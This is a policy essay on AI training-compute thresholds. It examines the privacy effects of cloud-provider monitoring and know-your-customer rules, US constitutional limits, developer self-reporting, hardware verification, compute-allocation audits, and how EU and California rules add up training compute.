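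In a passage about Chinese customers' use of American chips through the cloud, Egan and Heim write that their approach "does not require privacy trade-offs to be effective", because providers already know how much compute each customer uses. Providers do have this information for billing, but a customer may accept that and still object to the provider sharing it with the government. The scheme would also need providers to cooperate to prevent evasion, and Egan and Heim recommend guidance on how competitors can share information without breaking antitrust law. Billing doesn't normally involve sharing customer information with competitors.

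Heim and Koessler come closest to arguing that a threshold is justified solely because it covers few companies. They have general reservations about using compute to determine which measures a company must take, but make an exception for a threshold so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies. For example, they think a rule that uses compute to identify large cloud companies and requires them to verify their customers "can be justified, as it only targets a handful of companies".

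The handful of companies in that sentence would do the checking. They could have to check a far larger number of customers, depending on how much compute a customer must buy before the duty applies. Counting providers makes sense for estimating compliance costs, but the extent of surveillance depends on how many customers are checked.

Lennart Heim co-wrote all four academic papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than agreement among four separate teams would be. The papers are nonetheless careful about the limits of thresholds, and none defends all five premises. Premise 5 has the least support. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess the threshold periodically. Heim and Koessler say it could be lowered to keep up with more efficient training methods or raised to spare models that have turned out to be safe.

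Even the Transformer essay promises a "handful" of regulated companies only if the threshold slowly rises. It leaves aside whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run, which it calls a difficult question. Advocates of thresholds have therefore mostly not promised that a cutoff will stay fixed. They would have trouble doing so, since the CJEU expects governments to revise a targeting measure when circumstances change.

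### What it costs to cross the line

Premise 2 is the easiest to check with arithmetic. If an H100-class chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its peak speed, and rents for $2 an hour, then in a 90-day run it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations and costs $4,320. Dividing the run's total compute by 3.1 × 10^21 gives the number of chips needed.

| Training compute | Chips needed for 90 days | Rental cost | Where the figure has appeared |
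|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 | $140 million | California, New York and Illinois laws |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 | $14 million | EU AI Act |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 320 | $1.4 million | Proposals for a moratorium on larger models |
| 10^23 FLOP | about 32 | $140,000 | Executive Order 14110, for biological-sequence models |

A training run needs fewer chips if they are newer, but it does not always cost less. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the same kind of arithmetic, 2.25 times the H100's speed. At 40 percent utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 14,000 B200s instead of 32,000 H100s. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, it would cost about $123 million. The run costs less than in the table only if a B200 rents for less than $4.50 an hour.

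Published estimates vary much more than that. Heim and Koessler put a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming $1.80 per H100-hour and a faster rate of useful work than the table does. Sastry and colleagues say that this much compute would cost at least $100 million, but their supporting calculation is for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the size, at $5.60 per chip-hour. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 would cost roughly $520 million. The highest of these figures is more than seven times the lowest, mainly because of different assumptions about prices and chip performance.

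These costs cover only the final run. A developer also has to pay researchers, buy or prepare data, and run many smaller experiments first. The final version of SB 1047 covered a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the training compute also cost more than $100 million. Under the table's assumptions, the cost test would have excluded very little at first, but more as prices fell.

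The cost of a 10^26 run rules out individuals and nearly all university groups, but plenty of banks, oil companies and retailers could spend $140 million on one. They stay out of frontier training because they lack the specialists and have little reason to compete with firms that sell access to frontier models. Premise 2 therefore depends on companies' business plans as well as their budgets, and it could weaken even if the price of computing stayed the same.

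One row further down, however, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, which a startup can raise in a single funding round. According to Heim and Koessler, as of July 2024 the only model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25 FLOP was Inflection-2, made by the startup Inflection. A well-funded research institute can afford a run of 10^24 FLOP, and a run of 10^23 costs less than many American software engineers earn in a year.

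Counts of actual models follow the same pattern. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that in mid-2024 no known model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, while more than 200 exceeded 10^23, up from two in 2017. Heim and Koessler's list of models estimated to be above 10^25 at that time included GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5, and they thought there might be a handful more. These counts are more than two years old, and falling costs will bring more developers above any fixed threshold.

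Thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 FLOP would both exempt nearly everyone, so saying so obscures most of the difference between them. If a cloud company had a million customers and five of them trained models above 10^26 FLOP, the higher threshold would exempt 99.9995 percent of its customers. If a different customer trained each of the 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, the lower threshold would exempt 99.98 percent. With ten times as many such customers, to allow for growth, it would still exempt 99.8 percent.

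Defenders of a 10^23 cutoff could truthfully say that it exempts almost every cloud customer, but it would also cover university departments and small companies that no one means by "frontier developers." The exempt share is close to 100 percent at every plausible cutoff because most cloud customers never train a large model. To judge a cutoff, we need to know who is in the remaining fraction of a percent.

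Recent figures from Anthropic complicate premise 2. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included some that advanced the frontier, and many took far less.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes a later clarification that the figure includes the training done after the main pre-training run. So the models do not fall below 10^26 merely because Anthropic left out the later stages that the state laws count. In a reply, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models rather than all of them, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26.

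If so, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under California's definition, because one model above the threshold is enough, though many of its models would be below it. The disclosure supports the claim that very little training exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but it also makes it harder to argue that the risk lies in training above that threshold.

It also conflicts with a figure Sacks used a few days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that the leading models are at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times the proposed threshold. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and possibly less than 10^25. When outsiders and developers differ this much about the size of current training runs, a legislature can't be very confident about how many firms or models a given cutoff will cover.

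### What small numbers prove

If all five premises are true, the measure covers a small class connected to its aim, and the class will stay small or change only with the frontier. None of the premises concerns what the government does to the members of that class. A law that let officials read every message sent inside the five largest AI companies would exempt every other company, but it would still intrude severely on the people who work at those five.

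A threshold that covers only five firms can still affect a great many people, because those firms hold information about their employees, business partners and users. Reporting the size of a training run reveals nothing about these people, but handing over records of how customers use a finished model could reveal a lot. The threshold limits only which developers must disclose information, so the rest of the law has to limit what they disclose.

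A rule that covers few developers may also cover the wrong ones. A law that monitored only AI companies with names beginning with Q would be objective, predictable and extremely narrow, but it would fail because the first letter of a name has no connection with danger. Compute is a far better criterion, but only because of premise 3. Premise 2 adds nothing, because a restrictive enough criterion can make any class small.

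Moving the cutoff to support either premise 2 or premise 3 weakens the other. A higher cutoff covers fewer firms but is more likely to miss a dangerous model, while a lower one catches more dangerous models but also more firms that pose no danger. A defender who claims that the class is tiny and that it contains the risky models has to show that a single cutoff achieves both. Heim and Koessler describe the right level as highly uncertain and warn that a threshold may be too high or too low in these ways.

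They also propose handling the trade-off by setting higher thresholds for stricter, more intrusive requirements, other things being equal. A law might require a short notice at 10^25 FLOP and detailed reports only at 10^26. This is sensible for both privacy and burden, but it means that nobody can judge whether a cutoff is narrow enough without knowing which requirements it triggers.

Even "proportionate in scope" requires a premise missing from the list, that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as well. A court tests this at the necessity step. An obvious alternative to provider reporting is for developers to report on themselves, as they do under the three state laws. If the few firms above 10^26 already tell the government what they are doing, a cloud company's reports on the same training runs mostly repeat what officials know.

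Provider reports would add new information mainly when a developer hides a large run or fails to realise that it has crossed the threshold. The Transformer essay calls hidden runs "vanishingly unlikely". It argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when it would have a good chance of being caught. If that is right, thresholds are hard to evade, but provider reports would also detect very little.

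Supporters of provider reporting can answer that companies are honest partly because they expect someone to check. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly argues that a threshold will be ineffective if regulators cannot tell whether a developer has reached it.

That is a fair reason to want a source of information outside the developer. It could justify an occasional audit of a known developer's cloud bills, which would involve no other customers. Routine reporting is needed only to discover developers the government doesn't know about, and a cloud company can't search for those without examining the accounts of customers who turn out to be below the threshold.

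## Whether customers below the threshold are really left unobserved

A cloud company has to know something about all its customers to find the ones who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. How much this matters for customers below the threshold depends on what the company learns about them, how long it keeps the information and whether any of it reaches the government. A law could leave these customers out of every government report and still require the company to check their passports or store their records for years.

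### Four stages of observation

Monitoring by a compute provider has four stages, and a threshold may limit some of them without limiting the rest.

| Stage | What the provider does | Who is affected under a 10^26 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Records how many chips each customer uses and for how long | Every customer, with or without the rule |
| Identity checks | Verifies who the customer is | Only customers near or above the line, if the law stops there |
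| Retention | Keeps records for a period the law sets | Anyone whose records the law covers, possibly every customer |
| Reporting | Passes information to a public authority | Customers above the line, or some of them |

Premise 4, that nobody observes the people and firms below the cutoff, holds for reporting under almost any scheme, provided the company counts correctly, but it fails for metering under every scheme. Whether it holds for identity checks and retention depends on how lawmakers write the rule, and the proposals so far differ a good deal.

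### What a provider already knows

The best reply to the privacy objection is that providers already meter their customers' usage to bill them. Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme relies on the chip-hours in those billing records, which reveal no code or data. A biology lab that rents eight chips for a weekend appears in the records whether or not the law sets a threshold.

For most accounts, the provider wouldn't need to add up the hours. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster a customer orders and how its chips are networked, both normally part of the order. Customers planning a very large job usually negotiate with a sales team and request the chips in advance, so the provider knows about the job before it starts.

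Suppose a provider ignores every account that has never held more than 1,000 H100s at once. Even at peak speed, an account at that limit would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilisation it would need about eight. The provider could therefore set aside nearly all its customers after one glance at the size of their orders. (The limit would have to come down as chips improve, since 1,000 B200s at peak speed would get there in about 17 months.)

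Egan and Heim also expect few customers to fall just short of the threshold. They think most will either use far less compute or clearly exceed the threshold from the start, because frontier training uses so much more compute than everything else. That is plausible for the final training run, but a provider sees only chip-hours, not individual training runs, and chip-hours are a poor guide to the size of any one model.

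Suppose a rule sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the provider looks more closely at any customer who reaches 50 percent of it. If the provider assumes that rented chips always run at peak speed, it will start looking when its count reaches 5 × 10^25. At 40 percent utilisation, the customer will have performed only 2 × 10^25 by then. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training it, because developers try things out along the way. The customer's largest model may therefore have taken only 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 operations, a twentieth to a tenth of the threshold. Even a provider that guessed the utilisation correctly would be looking into models at an eighth to a quarter of the threshold.

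At the rental prices assumed earlier, a run of that smaller size costs $7 million to $14 million. The developers in this range are startups and well-funded research institutes, which the law formally exempts.

Some of the customers a provider flags won't be training anything. A company that serves a popular chatbot from 5,000 rented H100s could pass 10^26 operations in under eight months, if the count assumes the chips run at peak speed. The provider has to ask the customer or study how it uses the chips to find out that they are running a finished model.

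The billing reply works very well for small customers but less well for medium-sized ones. Under a carefully written rule, someone renting a few dozen chips would lose almost no privacy. The rule would intrude on perhaps a few hundred organisations that use a lot of compute without being frontier developers, though no one has published a count.

### When a business record becomes a record for the state

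The billing reply also depends on the record staying the same once the law requires it. A cloud company that measures usage for its own purposes can delete the figures once the customer has paid, measure roughly and charge a flat rate, or promise cautious customers that it will keep very little. A legal duty to keep the record removes those choices, and customers can no longer bargain over them. Even if the numbers are identical, the company now keeps them for the state, which is why the CJEU treats compulsory retention as an interference even when nobody looks at the data.

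A legal duty is also likely to make providers keep more detailed records. Billing records only need enough detail to charge customers correctly. Records that support a compute threshold have to distinguish training from other work, show which accounts belong to the same owner, and be kept long enough for an inspector to check them. Detecting a large run that a customer has split among several accounts requires still more detail. Each addition is reasonable given the purpose of the law, but each also gives the provider more information about customers who never come near the threshold.

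A legislature can resist this by requiring providers only to check the records they already have and report what they find. It would then have to accept that providers will miss some large runs.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would begin identity checks only when a customer approaches the threshold, initially set at about the compute used for GPT-4. Providers would track each customer's accumulated chip-hours, with warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

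The checks are thorough. The provider would collect proof of incorporation and lists of directors and board members. For key personnel and owners, it would also collect full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The customer would have to describe in general terms what the computing was for. The provider would then monitor usage, for example for signs that a customer who had said it would only run a finished model was training one.

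Only customers who match a "high-risk" profile would be reported to the government. The profile could include being on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or asking for far more compute than the leading models typically need. Most customers above the threshold would therefore go unreported too.

However, the profile depends on more than compute. Evidence of strong links to a country of concern could include large amounts of data going to or from it, or a director's current affiliation with a research institution there. Billing records don't contain this information, so a provider has to gather it separately, but only on customers who are already in the checking process.

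This scheme leaves small customers alone about as well as provider monitoring can. Below the warning levels, providers only meter usage, and the records they must keep cover compute supplied or refused above the threshold. But Egan and Heim also see an opportunity to combine their scheme with the identity checks that President Trump ordered in January 2021. Providers would then run light checks on every customer and full checks at the frontier. That might be sensible policy, but the threshold would no longer determine whose identity a provider checks.

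### The Commerce Department's proposal

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal shows what happens when lawmakers combine the two. Its identity rules concerned foreign customers, and to discover who is foreign a provider has to ask everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted providers to collect certain details from existing and prospective customers, Americans included:

- name and address
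- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the IP addresses from which they used or managed the account.

Providers would then have had to verify the identities of the foreign customers. They would also have had to identify the "beneficial owners" of any company with an account, meaning the people who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25 percent of it.

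None of this depended on how much computing a customer used. The Bureau's definition of a cloud service included free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers. A student in Ohio who tried a rented server for an afternoon would have had to give the same basic details as a company renting 30,000 chips.

The Bureau believed that many providers already collected this information. But companies and other respondents to an earlier consultation had told it that practice varied and that providers normally collected only an email address and a payment method. The rule would have made some providers collect more than they needed for business. Officials seem to have recognized this problem, because they asked for comments on whether providers should have to securely delete the data on accounts that turned out to be purely American. They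 also dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers, which they thought too burdensome and unnecessary.

The second half of the proposal dealt with training runs, and its reports would have included much more than a name and a number of operations. Allison and Triolo (2024) write in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that the reports would have covered the expected amount of computing power, the start and completion dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including any past breaches. They point out that providers could see when a customer used a great deal of compute, but not how the customer trained or tested a model. Providers would probably have to rely on what customers told them about that.

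Allison and Triolo wrote that American officials could call the rules "narrowly targeted" because only a handful of foreign companies would at first have the money and skill to train such models. That description is fair for the training-run reports, but the same rules would also have required basic details from anyone opening an account.

Opponents focused on the wider data collection. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, warned in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing customer information would itself introduce new privacy risks. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the effect on internet users who value the privacy of personal and commercial information. Neither group is neutral about the cost of regulation, but the text of the proposal supports them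 on this point.

Some commenters objected to the identity checks, but Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called them an important step. They wanted the Bureau to delay the reports on AI training until American allies had agreed to adopt matching rules.

Under the proposal, a reportable model also had to have capabilities that someone could use to assist or automate malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing passwords or spreading disinformation. The Secretary of Commerce was to set further technical conditions, which might include a compute threshold. If the Secretary had made a compute threshold the only test, providers could have used chip-hours to identify reportable models. The draft left open the possibility that they would have to judge capabilities themselves.

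Officials aimed to finish the rules by the end of 2024 but missed that date. A few weeks later, President Trump revoked the order behind the training-run reports, and no cloud company ever had to file one under the proposal. The order behind the identity checks survives, so the government could still revive those checks separately. That would be an odd outcome for anyone who supported the proposal for its narrow scope, because the identity checks have no compute threshold.

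### Selecting customers by their link to China

American policy has since moved further from FLOP counts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such data centres outside China to access Nvidia chips they couldn't import.

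A 10^26 rule applies to customers based on how much compute they have used for training, and their identity matters only afterwards. The chip rule starts with the customer's link to China. The supply of computing must also be significant, but it makes no difference whether the customer is training a frontier model or answering customer-service emails with an old one. A developer with no Chinese connection could train the largest model in the world without falling under the rule.

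The effect on customers in general may resemble that of the Commerce proposal. A data centre can't tell whether it supplies Chinese companies unless it knows who all its large customers are and who owns them. The rule has a clear target, but it gives operators a reason to check many customers who have nothing to do with China.

### What the US Constitution would allow

In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Lu (2025) examines how much information American law would let the government demand from compute providers. Lu concludes that the government could probably require them to report usage totals, but probably couldn't make them open encrypted data or build tools to decrypt it.

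The conclusion on usage totals rests on a rule about information that people give to businesses. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller reveals them to the phone company, which records them for ordinary business purposes. Lower courts have extended this rule to IP addresses. Lu expects those courts to treat the compute a customer buys and the logs of its use the same way.

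Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys themselves. They also sell "confidential computing", which hides the data from the cloud company even while the chips are processing it. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encrypting a text is more like translating it into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Courts have not settled the matter for data in the cloud.

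A duty to report raises a First Amendment issue because it forces a company to say something. Courts are lenient when the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial and the duty isn't too burdensome, and a count of chip-hours easily qualifies. An order to write decryption software would be harder to defend. Several courts have treated computer code as speech, and Lu argues that a cloud company forced to break its own encryption would be contradicting its public promises on privacy. A general backdoor would then have to meet the strictest constitutional standard, and Lu thinks it would fail because it would expose every customer to find a few.

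That part of the argument is less certain. Some scholars regard encryption software as purely functional and so outside the First Amendment. A court nearly decided the question in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means and the court never fully resolved it.

A rule that requires providers to report on a model's capabilities is more open to constitutional challenge than one that covers only computing power. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for three months. The provider can say how many operations that allows, and nobody can seriously dispute the figure. If the law also requires the provider to report whether the resulting model could help a hacker, the provider has to judge what the model is for, which uses count as malicious and whether the model would be any good at them. Lu thinks such a report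 is no longer purely factual, so the lenient First Amendment standard might not apply.

The provider would also need evidence for its opinion. It could ask the customer, who may not tell the truth. It could guess from the pattern of use, but this is weak evidence of what a model has learned. For better evidence it would have to examine the training data or the model, and if the customer has encrypted them, it would need a way around the encryption. A single phrase about capabilities can therefore put pressure on a provider to inspect its customers' data and models, when it would otherwise only have to count their compute.

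Pressure of this kind also matters under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts the government but not private companies acting for their own reasons. If a company searches its customers' data mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent. Federal courts have held that technology companies are not government agents when they voluntarily scan for images of child abuse, even though the law requires them to report what they find, because no law requires them to search.

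Lu believes that the Commerce proposal was on the right side of this line, because a provider had to report only training runs it knew about. That may be too generous, since the Bureau defined "knowledge" to include an awareness that something was highly probable, and officials could infer that awareness from a company's "willful avoidance of facts". A provider that noticed an enormous job and chose not to ask about it might have been breaking the rule. Providers therefore had a good reason to search, even though the proposal did not order them to.

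If Lu is right that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect usage totals, it doesn't protect small customers' totals either. By the same reasoning, Congress could require cloud companies to report every customer's chip-hours, including those of the biology lab with its eight chips. Only the statutory threshold would protect the privacy of customers below 10^26 operations, and a later statute could lower it.

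Lu recommends limiting reports to objective usage figures, but acknowledges that the information easiest to collect without invading privacy is not the most useful for judging danger. A threshold scheme that avoids the constitutional problems must therefore operate without evidence of the models' capabilities.

### Leaving the reporting to developers

A developer can supply that evidence without anyone breaking encryption, since it knows what it has trained and can test the result. Reporting by developers also leaves small customers alone, because each firm counts only its own operations. However, the government then learns only about firms that choose to report.

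Allison and Triolo suggest a compromise for international use. Developers would report to their own governments, which could share selected information with each other, and American cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had filed its notice. The cloud companies would still have to determine which customers were large enough to need one. But they would not routinely send foreign firms' training details to Washington, and small customers would face only an initial check of their orders.

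Physical measurements might provide another check on a developer's honesty. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether an outsider could catch hidden training by measuring the electric current a chip draws. Kimpson used a coil around the cable to record 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a finished model, or training. A detection program learned the current patterns of the first two states and flagged anything else.

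The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of time segments that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in one of five ways. One disguise was to alternate between training and permitted work, and the program caught all 188 such episodes, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

This is good for privacy because the coil reveals what kind of work a chip is doing but not its content. It is still some way from being a working inspection system. If each of 32,000 chips produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face about 87,000 a day, although the rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. An operator could also cheat by training during the initial recording, since the program might then treat training as normal and give no warning.

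The method is also better suited to a data centre that a single developer uses than to a shared one, where the coils would measure the work of every customer whose job ran on the monitored chips.

### The users of a watched developer

A frontier developer has many millions of customers of its own, who use its models to write letters, ask about symptoms and do their jobs. Detailed records of what the developer's chips do would cover these people too.

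*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) illustrates the problem. It proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power between research that makes models more capable, other research, and serving customers. The aim is to slow dangerous progress by moving compute away from capabilities research, and to let outsiders confirm that a company has done so.

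Each company would keep a database accounting for all the compute it uses. Each entry for a customer's use of a model would identify the customer by a login or an API key, the code that links a program to an account. It would also record the chip type, the period of use, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the exchange feeds into training. The entry would include a transcript of the exchange unless the company has agreed with the customer to retain no data. One sample entry shows a single signed-in user who used 52,000 tokens and 0.4 chip-hours.

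Dean and Larsen need customers in the database because a company could otherwise hide its own research among their traffic. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that a firm could evade almost any limit by doing forbidden research on chips that nobody was checking effectively. It might label the research as customer service, or have a publicly available model do the work and bring the results back into the company. An auditor who ignored customer traffic would leave room to hide a lot of research, and Kimpson's coil wouldn't help much, because a model runs in the ordinary way whether it is doing research for its maker or answering a customer.

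The proposal gives users some protection. The company would keep the database and publish only the share of compute that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, serving customers takes 19 percent of the compute and capabilities research takes 64 percent. An independent auditor would verify the figures, so the government wouldn't need to see any individual's record. The log would exclude conversations from customers with a no-retention agreement.

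Businesses can often negotiate no-retention agreements, but ordinary chatbot users usually can't, so the protection is weakest for the people with the most personal conversations. Such an agreement also removes only the transcript. The entry would still show which account used which model, when and how heavily. In that respect it resembles the telephone records kept under the directive that the CJEU struck down.

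AI companies, like cloud companies, already hold much of this information to run their services and bill for them, and the same limit applies. Dean and Larsen want companies to adopt the system voluntarily at first, but they want the disclosures to carry legal liability as soon as possible. A company that faces penalties for a wrong figure will want to keep the records that support it. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail, so the proposal's treatment of users may well change.

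A less intrusive version seems possible. The company could log total customer traffic for each model and data centre, and let the auditor draw a small random sample of individual entries with the account names removed. The auditor would then be less likely to notice research disguised as customer service, especially if the company spread it across many accounts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks such deception is.

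## How training runs are added up, and who that brings in

The first premise of the targeting argument is that the duty applies only to training above the cutoff. But a developer rarely trains a model in a single computation. After pre-training, the developer runs rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. These rounds often use data that another model generated. Another company may then train the model further. A cutoff of 10^26 operations therefore doesn't determine who is covered unless an aggregation rule defines which of these computations count toward one total.

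A rule can add up compute over a model's life, across the companies that work on it in turn, or across all the accounts, cloud providers and affiliated firms that one customer uses. Laws aimed at developers count by model. A cloud company sees customers and chip-hours, so it can only count by customer, which can bring in quite different organisations than counting by model would.

### Over the life of one model

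Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage alone reaches a threshold of 10^26, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether such later training counted.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, so the model in the example is a frontier model. This rule has become more important as developers use more compute in the later stages. In a study of training compute thresholds for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute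 for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, even after release, as work on the same model. The total should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

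| Computation | European guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
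| Training a larger model that this one learns from | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The rule on discarded samples can decide whether a model crosses the European cutoff of 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^24 operations training a small model on text generated by a larger one. The larger model uses a trillion parameters for each token, so each token takes about 2 × 10^12 operations to generate. If it generates a trillion tokens and the developer keeps them all, this adds 2 × 10^24 operations and the total stays below the cutoff. If it generates ten trillion and the developer keeps the best tenth, the same small model trains on the same amount of text, but generating that text adds 2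 × 10^25 operations and brings the total well above the cutoff.

A lifetime total also never falls. If a developer updates a model of 6 × 10^25 operations every three months, using 5 × 10^24 each time, the ninth update takes the total past 10^26 in the model's third year, even though no single run was large by the law's standards. The European Commission therefore tells developers whose first estimate falls short to keep monitoring compute for as long as the model exists. It also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model whose true total was slightly above 10^25.

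Neither text says clearly how to count compute when one base model has several descendants. A developer might train a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then make ten specialised versions using 5 × 10^24 operations each. Each version has a total of 6.5 × 10^25 if counted separately, while the whole family totals 1.1 × 10^26, counting the base once.

These uncertainties barely weaken the claim that a 10^26-operation cutoff reaches only large firms. The operations all come from a developer that has already spent tens of millions of dollars, and that developer counts them itself, so nobody has to examine anyone else's work.

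### When another company continues the training

Suppose that one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Under SB 53, only the compute that a developer itself uses, or intends to use, can make it a frontier developer. On a plain reading, neither company qualifies, although the finished model took more than 10^26 operations and could count as a frontier model.

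The law also counts affiliates' revenue when determining whether a company is a "large" frontier developer, but it has no such rule for compute. If the two companies in the example were subsidiaries of the same parent, the law as written would combine their revenue but not their compute. A court might reject that reading if the parent had set up the subsidiaries to avoid the law.

The narrow definition protects small developers, because somebody who adapts a published frontier model for a few hundred dollars doesn't inherit its compute and become a frontier developer. The vetoed SB 1047 was stricter with companies that built on others' models. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Even that rule wouldn't have covered the example, because the starting model was trained with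 fewer than 10^26 operations.

Under the European Commission's relative test, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of 6 × 10^25 is 2 × 10^25, so the second company in the example would be well over that threshold. Since the original model was above the European cutoff, the modified one would also count as a systemic risk, and the second company would itself have to notify the Commission.

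The Commission chose a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. With a fixed number, the same change would trigger duties for one model and not for another. But using a fraction, a third, sets a low threshold for small models. The guidelines treat models above 10^23 operations that generate language, images or video as general-purpose in most cases, and a company that substantially modifies one has to document the change, publish a summary of the new training data and have a copyright policy. These duties are much lighter than those for systemic-risk models, but they apply to firms nowhere near the frontier.

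A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's compute applies a third of the legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. At the rental prices assumed earlier, these amounts of compute cost about $4.7 million and $47,000.

For very large models, this fallback oddly sets a much lower limit for companies that can't find out how much compute the original training took. If it took 5 × 10^26 operations, a company that knows this can use up to about 1.7 × 10^26 to modify the model before it takes on the duties of a systemic-risk developer, while a company that can't find out takes them on at a fiftieth of that amount. The Commission says few modifications may currently meet the one-third test, but it expects the number to grow.

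Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", makes the chain harder to follow, because the student may inherit much of the teacher's ability without its compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose ways to close this gap and three others:

| Technique | Proposed remedy | Effect on a 10^26 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, at once or in instalments | Stays at 10^26 |
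| Distillation and similar reuse | Cover every student whose teacher is above the cutoff, or lower the cutoff for students about tenfold | Falls to 10^25, or no longer depends on the student's compute |
| Model expansion, which adds untrained parameters to a trained model | Allow for compute savings of 20 to 76 percent | Falls to 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25 |
| Unusually heavy computation when the model answers a request | Convert the excess into equivalent training compute and add it | Depends on how people run the model |

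The 15 percent figure comes from published experiments on how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. Error varied by about 1 percent by chance in those experiments, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2 percent improvement, which takes 14.4 percent more compute. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. The rule would therefore exclude nearly all of the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models they found on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. That seems a sensible way to count disguised retraining without tracking hobbyists.

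The remedy for distillation is much more likely to bring in small developers. Pistillo and Villalobos think it would be manageable because, at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. But those figures count organisations that had done large training runs, and distillation is attractive because it doesn't need one. They concede that the number of developers using such techniques could rise significantly, and give the example of Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six trained on the output of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

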